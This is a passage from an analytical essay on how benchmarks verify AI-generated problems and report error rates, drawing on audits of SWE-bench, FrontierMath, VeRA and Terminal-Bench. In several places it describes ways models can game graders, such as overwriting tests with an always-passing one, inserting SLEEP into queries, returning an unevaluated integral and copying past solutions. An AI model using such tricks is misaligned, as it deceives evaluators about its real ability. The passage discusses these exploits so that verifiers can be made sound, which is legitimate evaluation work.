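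The list also omits the judge's error rates, the models' roles and the selection rule. The paper itself reports more than its list requires. It names GPT-5 as both setter and judge, reports the human check of 50 variants, and gives the limits on running the generated programs (by default 300 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory). It also breaks down the rejections: 3.1 percent at a check for contradictions, 44.0 percent at the judge and 0.7 percent for running out of time. According to the caption, the table includes the denominators of these percentages, but they are missing.

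The appendix contains a short program for running the generated code safely, with a note that it is only illustrative and that the production system works differently. That is a reasonable way to explain a method, but documentation has to identify the exact version of the code that produced the published problems. Otherwise readers may look for faults in the wrong program.

### Wordings for three kinds of claim

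Lai and colleagues also want separate claims for hard-verified and soft-verified results, and example sentences show best what that means. For a set with a hard verifier, a developer might write:

> Model M solved 400 of 500 integrals. SymPy confirmed that the derivative of every stored answer equals the integrand for real x, and graded M's answers the same way.

A reader can conclude that, unless the software made a mistake, all 500 problems have an answer and M gave a correct one at least 400 times. M may have solved a few more, because SymPy can fail to recognise a correct answer. The 80 percent success rate may not hold for the integrals in a textbook, because they come from a different source.

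For a set with a soft verifier, the sentence needs a measured error rate:

> M matched the stored answer on 300 of 500 problems. A language model, J, accepted all 500. Two mathematicians checked a random sample of 100 and found 8 invalid.

Here the reader can only estimate how many problems are valid. If 8 percent of the whole set is invalid, that is 40 problems. If M failed all of them, it solved 300 of the 460 valid ones, or 65 percent instead of 60. Because the sample had only 100 problems, the invalid share could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 percent, which would put M's score on the valid problems between 62 and 71 percent. Without the sentence about the mathematicians, the reader would know only that M's answers matched the stored ones 300 times.

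A report on both sets should keep the two results apart:

> M solved 400 of 500 integrals, which SymPy checked. It matched the stored answer on 300 of 500 general problems, which J accepted. The estimate that 8 percent of problems are invalid applies only to the general problems.

This supports both of the earlier conclusions, but not a single figure for M's ability in mathematics. A headline of "70 percent on 1,000 verified problems" would be correct arithmetic, but it would hide where the uncertainty is. Suppose a later model solves every integral and all 460 valid general problems. Its pooled score is 96 percent, which suggests that the model still has a small weakness. The separate scores are 100 and 92 percent, which shows that every failure is in the half where about 8 percent of the problems are broken. The pooled score also depends on the mix of problems. If the developers added another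 500 integrals of the same difficulty, M's score would rise from 70 to 73 percent without any improvement in M.

Lai and colleagues report their two kinds of problem in separate tables, and in their limitations section they restrict the claim of exact validity to integrals. The main text makes broader claims. The introduction says the verifier makes it "impossible for the setter to hack the reward system" with invalid problems, before it has distinguished hard from soft. The method description says the check keeps invalid and underspecified problems out of training, but the limitations section says the judge can accept both underspecified problems and attempts to game the reward. Someone who read only the first few pages would therefore take away a claim that the paper supports only for integrals.

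A single problem can also depend on both kinds of check, as with the VeRA-H labels. Cheng and colleagues call these labels certified, but it would be more informative to write "a program computed each stored answer, and GPT-5 judged that the answer fits the question." Readers could then see that the claim is only as strong as GPT-5's judgement.

VeRA's main results table also pools variants that were checked in different ways. It lists 3,729 equivalent variants as "verified", but 871 of them (23 percent) are GPQA-Diamond science questions, which VeRA accepted when a model usually gave the expected answer. Most of the rest are grade-school problems from GSM8K, and without those the share would be 80 percent. The paper's appendix states that the method for GPQA-Diamond is less rigorous than checking by program. Cheng and colleagues argue that faulty labels can't explain a change in score, but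 their argument relies on the seed check, so it doesn't cover these questions, which had no program to check.

### What existing standards ask for

In 2018, *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a standard document explaining why it exists, what it contains, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. A verifier's entries on sources and changes would fit well in such a document, though most of the datasheet's questions are about data that people gather, not a program that decides which answers are right. *BetterBench*, by Anka Reuel and colleagues in 2024, extended the idea to benchmarks with a list of 46 good practices, from design to maintenance. It found that most of the 24 benchmarks it assessed didn't report whether their results were statistically significant.

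Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist comes closer to a verifier record. It distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. τ-bench fails on task validity because the do-nothing agent passes without knowing any airline rules. KernelBench fails on outcome validity because its grader accepts faulty programs.

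These conditions don't correspond exactly to admission and grading. An integral can be valid and have a correct reference answer, but still violate task validity because a solver can guess the answer from the integral's shape. This possibility is worth adding to the record's entry on assumptions.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. None met every criterion for reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. In the most extreme case, SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the agent. Without the password, an agent could still overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100 percent without doing any of the work.

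The checklist includes many of the record's entries: tool versions, answer formats, evidence of a judge's accuracy and consistency, and figures for the effect of known flaws. Its 13 reporting items, as the paper describes them, don't cover which models wrote the problems, how those problems were selected for difficulty or how many a verifier rejected. This may be because people wrote most of the tasks that Zhu and colleagues had in mind. The checklist also awards one point or none for each item, so a benchmark whose judge has a documented accuracy of 70 percent could earn the same point as one whose judge has 98 percent. A record should therefore give the accuracy figure itself.

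A completed checklist can be short. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, covers it in two paragraphs of an appendix. It explains how the benchmark keeps agents away from the test data and who computes the scores, and it says the main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

Governments have begun to write guidance too. The American standards institute NIST asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 NAAIMES, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its recommendations correspond to the record's entries on error rates and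 changes. Evaluators should validate automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample and check the grader for bias. If they adjust the procedure along the way, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

NAAIMES wrote its guidance for people who run existing tests and explicitly left out how to build new ones. It asks them to document how accurate a benchmark's claims are, based on what they know of its construction and validation, which they can do only if the developers have published that information. NAAIMES also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score easily. The same pressure applies to hard verifiers, since a developer who wants only exact claims may end up testing only integrals.

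### Does disclosure repair anything?

Documentation doesn't fix broken problems, but a measured error rate lets readers adjust the scores. With one, a reader can turn M's 60 percent into a range of 62 to 71 percent on valid problems. A statement that a judge "can accept subtle errors" is much less useful, because it applies to every judge and gives readers no way to adjust a score.

Writing the entries can also reveal faults. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and learns from the delay. The verifier looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log without running, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This fault had overstated performance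 by 32.5 percent. The revision is only one case, chosen by the checklist's own developers, who didn't compare the checklist with ordinary debugging. Still, it suggests that asking what a pass assumes can be worthwhile before release.

The opposite worry is that a published verifier is easier to exploit. To pass the check for integrals, a solver needs a function with the right derivative, but it could get one by handing back the question and answering "∫ f(x) dx". SymPy can store this as an unevaluated integral whose derivative is f(x), so the check F′ = f succeeds. The format check may well exclude such answers, but Lai and colleagues don't say so. A developer who read the rule could train a model to use this loophole, but a reviewer could also spot it and close it by banning the integral sign. If the rule were secret, a model in training might still stumble on the trick and be rewarded for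 it, and outsiders would have no chance to warn anyone.

Disclosure is riskier with other verifiers. A developer who knows the exact inputs in a test suite can write a program that returns the stored outputs. One who knows the judge model and its prompt can train a solver to produce answers that the judge accepts. The verifier's developers could therefore publish the rules but withhold the problems. For a test suite, they would describe the kinds of input and the measured error rates, but not publish the inputs.

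VeRA looks well suited to this, since its programs can produce new problems after a model's training has ended. But to make results reproducible, Cheng and colleagues compute the random numbers for each problem from the seed's identifier, the program's identifier and a running number. Anyone who has the released programs can therefore work out the next test's problems in advance. Adding a secret number to the calculation would prevent that. The developers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret number before the test and reveal the number afterwards. Everyone could then rebuild the problems and confirm from the fingerprint that nobody had switched to a more convenient set.

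Keeping the sampled problems secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train on the generator. VeRA's apple problem allows only 4,851 pairs of numbers, few enough to train on all of them. A larger generator still produces patterns that a model can learn, so the test's developers would have to withhold the templates and generators too, at least until they retire the test. NIST has started a similar programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it tests models on data they can't have seen in advance, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

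Even then, the developers can publish most of the record, because the conventions, tool versions, error rates, models, selection rule and rejection counts reveal very little about any particular problem. But readers can't check these entries against problems they aren't allowed to see, so somebody outside the project needs access to the withheld material.

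## Who should check the problems, and does checking work?

An outsider with access to withheld problems can still repeat the setter's mistake, so access alone doesn't make the check independent. VeRA's triangle problem has a stored answer of 600, but 375 is also defensible. A mathematician who sees the 600 first will probably set up the law of cosines, get 600 and approve the problem. One who has only the wording may get 375, and then somebody has to find out why the answers differ.

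### What makes a check independent

An independent checker works from the problem statement and sees the reference answer only after writing down their own. The checker also does not use the setter's model or code, which could carry the setter's mistakes into the check.

A single blind checker can easily miss an ambiguity. If one reader in five would read the triangle problem in the way that gives 375, one checker has a 20 percent chance of exposing the ambiguity and five checkers have a 67 percent chance. The second figure assumes that the checkers' readings are independent, which may not hold even if they never meet. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent mistakes would explain.

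The checker also has to know the subject. An earlier round of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random, which Bercovich now considers a mistake. The reviewers had built tasks and could tidy up a submission, but tidying doesn't help when the underlying task is broken, and technical-sounding work can fool someone from another field. He wants reviewers who could solve the task and have built tasks before. In his experience, experts who haven't built tasks are good at finding faults but can rarely certify that a task is correct, because they don't foresee all the ways an agent might legitimately solve it or cheat. For research-level mathematics, the few people who meet both conditions may well know the problem's author.

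Different people can check different parts. Epoch AI has a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It grades them with a proof checker that was designed to withstand cheating and comes from the organisation that develops Lean, so the grading doesn't depend on Epoch AI's own code. The formal statements are a weaker point. An existing project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI translate the other 18. Those 18 passed a first review, but Epoch AI's staff say they aren't Lean experts and are looking for people who are.

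### Solving the problem another way

Solving a problem blind is the most direct check, but it can cost a specialist hours or days. Sometimes a cheaper route gives nearly the same assurance. For the integral in the opening example, a program can estimate the area under the integrand from x = 0 to x = 1 without knowing any antiderivative. Simpson's rule, a standard formula for such estimates, gives 0.1074 with five points. The stored answer F predicts

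F(1) − F(0) = (1 − π/4)/2 ≈ 0.1073

If the setter had stored (x + arctan x)/(1 + x²) by mistake, the prediction would be 0.8927. The estimate uses no symbolic algebra, so SymPy's simplification rules can't affect it. The method would also catch −arctan(1/x), the earlier answer that jumps at zero.

Such a program is a second verifier, written from the problem alone. Bercovich's idea of having two experts each write a verifier can be applied in the same way, by running both verifiers on the same submissions and examining every case where the verdicts differ. He thinks unfair verifiers often come from authors who work backwards from their own solution. This is easy to overlook when the data is invented. He compares it to inventing a cipher that looks simple but that nobody else can break, because only the inventor knows the answer.

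### Adding hints

For problems that every solver fails, Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints, such as the name of the method, to see whether a solver can then reach the accepted answer. VHG's triangle problem would be a good candidate. A solver given the law of tangents and the side ratio 13 : 15 should get −1/14. If the grader rejects that answer, the stored answer is probably wrong.

When a guided solver succeeds, the difficulty lay in choosing the approach, and Bercovich calls the verifier fair "conditional on the method". But a hint can also fix a flaw in the problem. If you tell a solver of VeRA's triangle problem that angle AIO is 60°, it will get 600 and pass, although the original wording may still allow 375.

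You can use that effect deliberately by adding only the disputed detail. Bercovich concludes that if the task then goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew a fact that fits in one sentence. He would also ask the task's author beforehand what makes it hard, then read the failed attempts. If the author says the hard part is finding an algorithm, but every attempt fails on the output format, the task is hard for the wrong reason.

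Liu and colleagues use a related check on numerical tasks, which they call an achievability probe. They solve every case by the method the specification prescribes and record the error. In the integral example, five-point Simpson's rule is off by about 0.00008. If the task prescribed that method and the verifier allowed an error of only 0.00001, every solver that followed the instructions would fail. On the first run, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't meet. They also deleted one case because they couldn't show that its threshold was reachable.

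### When the solvers agree with each other

In one of Liu and colleagues' accounting tasks, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference program had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. Looking for such agreement takes little effort because it requires only the answers from failed attempts.

Agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, though. In another task, four submissions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The shape's outline crossed itself, and the software that generated the task repaired the outline before measuring the area, while the grading software did not. For example, a bow tie with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2), in that order, covers an area of 2, but the usual formula for a polygon's area gives 0 because the two halves count with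 opposite signs. Liu and colleagues now check that the generating and grading software compute the same quantity before they declare a reference wrong.

Researchers logged 28 verifier defects in a benchmark of 23 tasks, and in all but one case they had first blamed the model. Of these defects, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and 2 made it accept wrong work. That ratio probably reflects how the researchers searched as well as how verifiers fail. They have a reason to investigate when a strong model fails, but a wrong program that passes just adds a point to the score.

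### Submitting wrong answers on purpose

Someone has to try to cause false acceptances to find them. Liu and colleagues ran each task without an agent and confirmed that the untouched starting files failed. The same test would have exposed the flaw in the τ-bench airline tasks, which an agent could pass by doing nothing.

More elaborate wrong answers can expose subtler faults, such as the fluid-simulation verifier's reliance on a number that the program reported about itself. Liu and colleagues now recommend recalculating any such number from the submitted work. They had already done this in a computer-chip layout task, where the verifier measured the total wire length itself.

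For VHG's integrals, a checker could submit the reference answer with one sign changed, the integrand itself, and the unevaluated integral "∫ f(x) dx". The verifier should reject all three. The same batch should include correct answers in unusual forms, since a verifier that rejects everything would pass a test made only of wrong answers. Bercovich recommends rerunning the normal solution after closing a loophole, because the repair can make the task impossible.

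### How many problems to read

Suppose a checker reads n randomly chosen problems and finds no errors. If a share p of all the problems were wrong, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

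| Problems read, no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. A checker who notices only half must check twice as many problems to get the same limit.

A random sample with no broken problems can be reassuring about the whole set, but many of the hardest problems could still be broken. Suppose a set has 1,000 problems, 50 of which no model has solved. If a random sample of 100 contains no broken problems, the full set could still contain almost 30. Broken problems are more likely to go unsolved, so most of them could be among those 50, and in the worst case more than half of the unsolved problems would be broken. The random sample would include only about five of the unsolved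 problems. Reading all 50 takes half as much work as reading the random sample and leaves no sampling uncertainty about that group.

### What audits of SWE-bench found

The best-documented audits cover problem sets that weren't automatically generated, so their error rates don't carry over to generated problems. But these audits do show how many errors can get past careful screening.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests, many taken from the real fix, grade its work. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

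OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what that screening missed. The new audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the code that a correct repair didn't need.
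- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- The other 7 had various faults.

Pylint checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it, and one task is to make those diagrams use information about data types. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails before the tests can run. An engineer writing a second set of tests from the description would be very unlikely to choose the same name.

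Another task comes from SymPy. The original repair fixed three faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 tasks make up about 16 percent of the full benchmark. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among those, since models pass them.

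GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so the faulty tests don't limit scores to 84 percent. Such a limit would have explained why the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the description. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model that has memorized the original repair can therefore pass a faulty test, while an equally capable model that hasn't memorized it would fail. OpenAI gave no corrected scores, but stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

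### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI based that recommendation on signs that models had memorised less of SWE-bench Pro. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a model may still get the wrong grade on a task it has never seen. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of these tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken.

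The engineers formed their own opinions before they saw the automated analysis, but they could see the tests and the reference solution. Reviewers need to see the tests to notice when they are too strict, but knowing the solution can make a vague description seem clearer than it is. Engineers who tried the task blind might therefore have found more faults. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Finding no broken tasks in a random sample of 100 from that group would have put the share of broken tasks there below about 3 percent.

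The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56, so by either count some broken tasks can be passed.

Lenient tests explain part of this. The engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1 percent (about 30). In other cases the models may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score. OpenAI again gave no corrected scores and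 withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's models are evaluated on these tests, so the company benefits if readers blame the tests when those models fail, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit. However, the engineers reported more faults than OpenAI's agents did, and the evidence of memorised solutions counted against OpenAI's models as well as its competitors'.

### How FrontierMath went from 5 percent to 42

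FrontierMath had expert reviewers from the beginning. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. The new version appeared a month later, and Epoch AI lists the changes:

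| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest tier did not have a higher share of faulty problems, but Epoch AI removed 14 percent of them, compared with under 2 percent in the other tiers. This may be because faults in research-level problems are harder to repair.

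Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the jump from 5 to 42 percent. If 42 percent of the problems had been faulty and the second reviewers had noticed every fault, a sample of 20 would have contained at most one faulty problem about 3 times in 10,000. Besiroglu and colleagues don't give their sample size, but it would have had to be tiny for chance to be the cause. The benchmark also grew after 2024, and Epoch AI may have counted smaller faults in 2026. If neither change mattered much, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in eight, and the 3/n rule would have been far too optimistic because it accounts for sampling error but not for errors that reviewers overlook.

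Epoch AI doesn't explain in its announcement how the AI-assisted review worked. A model might have solved the problems without seeing the answers, or compared the solutions with the answers, and these methods would miss different errors. Even so, the review found faults that two rounds of human checking had missed.

Scores rose after the correction, but Epoch AI reported similar rankings. The errors could still have had a large effect on a single model's score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent on the corrected Tier 4. A model that failed all 19 faulty problems in the old set and solved 75 percent of the other 31 would have scored about 46 percent. The real difference would be smaller if some of the errors did not keep models from getting credit. Rankings can stay the same because a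 wrong stored answer lowers every model's score equally if all of them could have solved the problem.

### Check the program or every problem?

Cheng and colleagues argue that people can't check difficult problems fast enough, and that they don't need to. Once VeRA has validated a program, every problem from it inherits a reliable answer. The cost per problem is

(cost of making the program)/N + cost of sampling

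where N is the number of problems drawn from the program. A contest program costs about $11, so with 1,000 problems each costs about a cent.

Bercovich wants "fewer, better tasks", with a human expert following each one from the first idea to the final version. Some Terminal-Bench tasks took well over forty hours of work by the author and reviewer, which at an assumed $100 an hour is more than $4,000 per task. He finds AI useful for reviewing, though he describes a model that called a task underspecified because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three metres. He says tasks get worse when the author also uses AI to answer the reviewer's comments. VeRA's pipeline works much like that, since the software returns failed programs to the language model for repair.

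VeRA's approach works best when one simple rule covers many cases. In the apple problem, for example, a second program could instantly check every possible pair of numbers. Bercovich's approach suits tasks that have little in common, such as repairing a particular computer system with hundreds of files. A validated program for such a task would produce only one problem, so validating it would save no effort.

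The audits don't settle the argument. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both had people review every problem, and both reviews missed many faults. Bercovich could reply that he doesn't mean reviewers who merely read a problem, but nobody has published an audit that compares them with the kind he does mean. There is even less evidence for checking programs, since VeRA's human check covered only 50 variants. After its two audits, OpenAI moved closer to Bercovich's view and called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers. It also noted that models now make faults much easier to find.

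An expert can also check the programs. Forty hours on one program that yields 1,000 problems would cost about $4 per problem at the same hourly rate. The expert could write a second program from the template's wording and compare the two on thousands of inputs, including extreme ones.

A second program could catch wrong answers to VeRA's chip problem, whose formula ignores how many chips there are. For a 2 by 2 grid, the formula gives (2² − 2)(2² − 2) + 2 = 6. Suppose there is only one chip of each colour. The program can try all 81 ways to leave each cell empty or put a white or black chip in it, and keep those that use only the available chips and leave no empty cell where the colour rules would allow another chip. It finds four, each with the two chips in opposite corners. The other two in the formula's count fill the grid with one colour, which takes four chips of that colour.

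The sample size for such an audit has to be the number of programs, because all the variants from one program can share its mistake. If a checker reads ten variants from each of 30 programs and finds no errors, n is 30 and the limit on the share of faulty programs is about 10 percent, rather than the 1 percent the table gives for 300 problems. Reading one variant from each of 300 programs would take the same number of readings and lower the limit to 1 percent, but only for faults that show up in the variant the checker reads.
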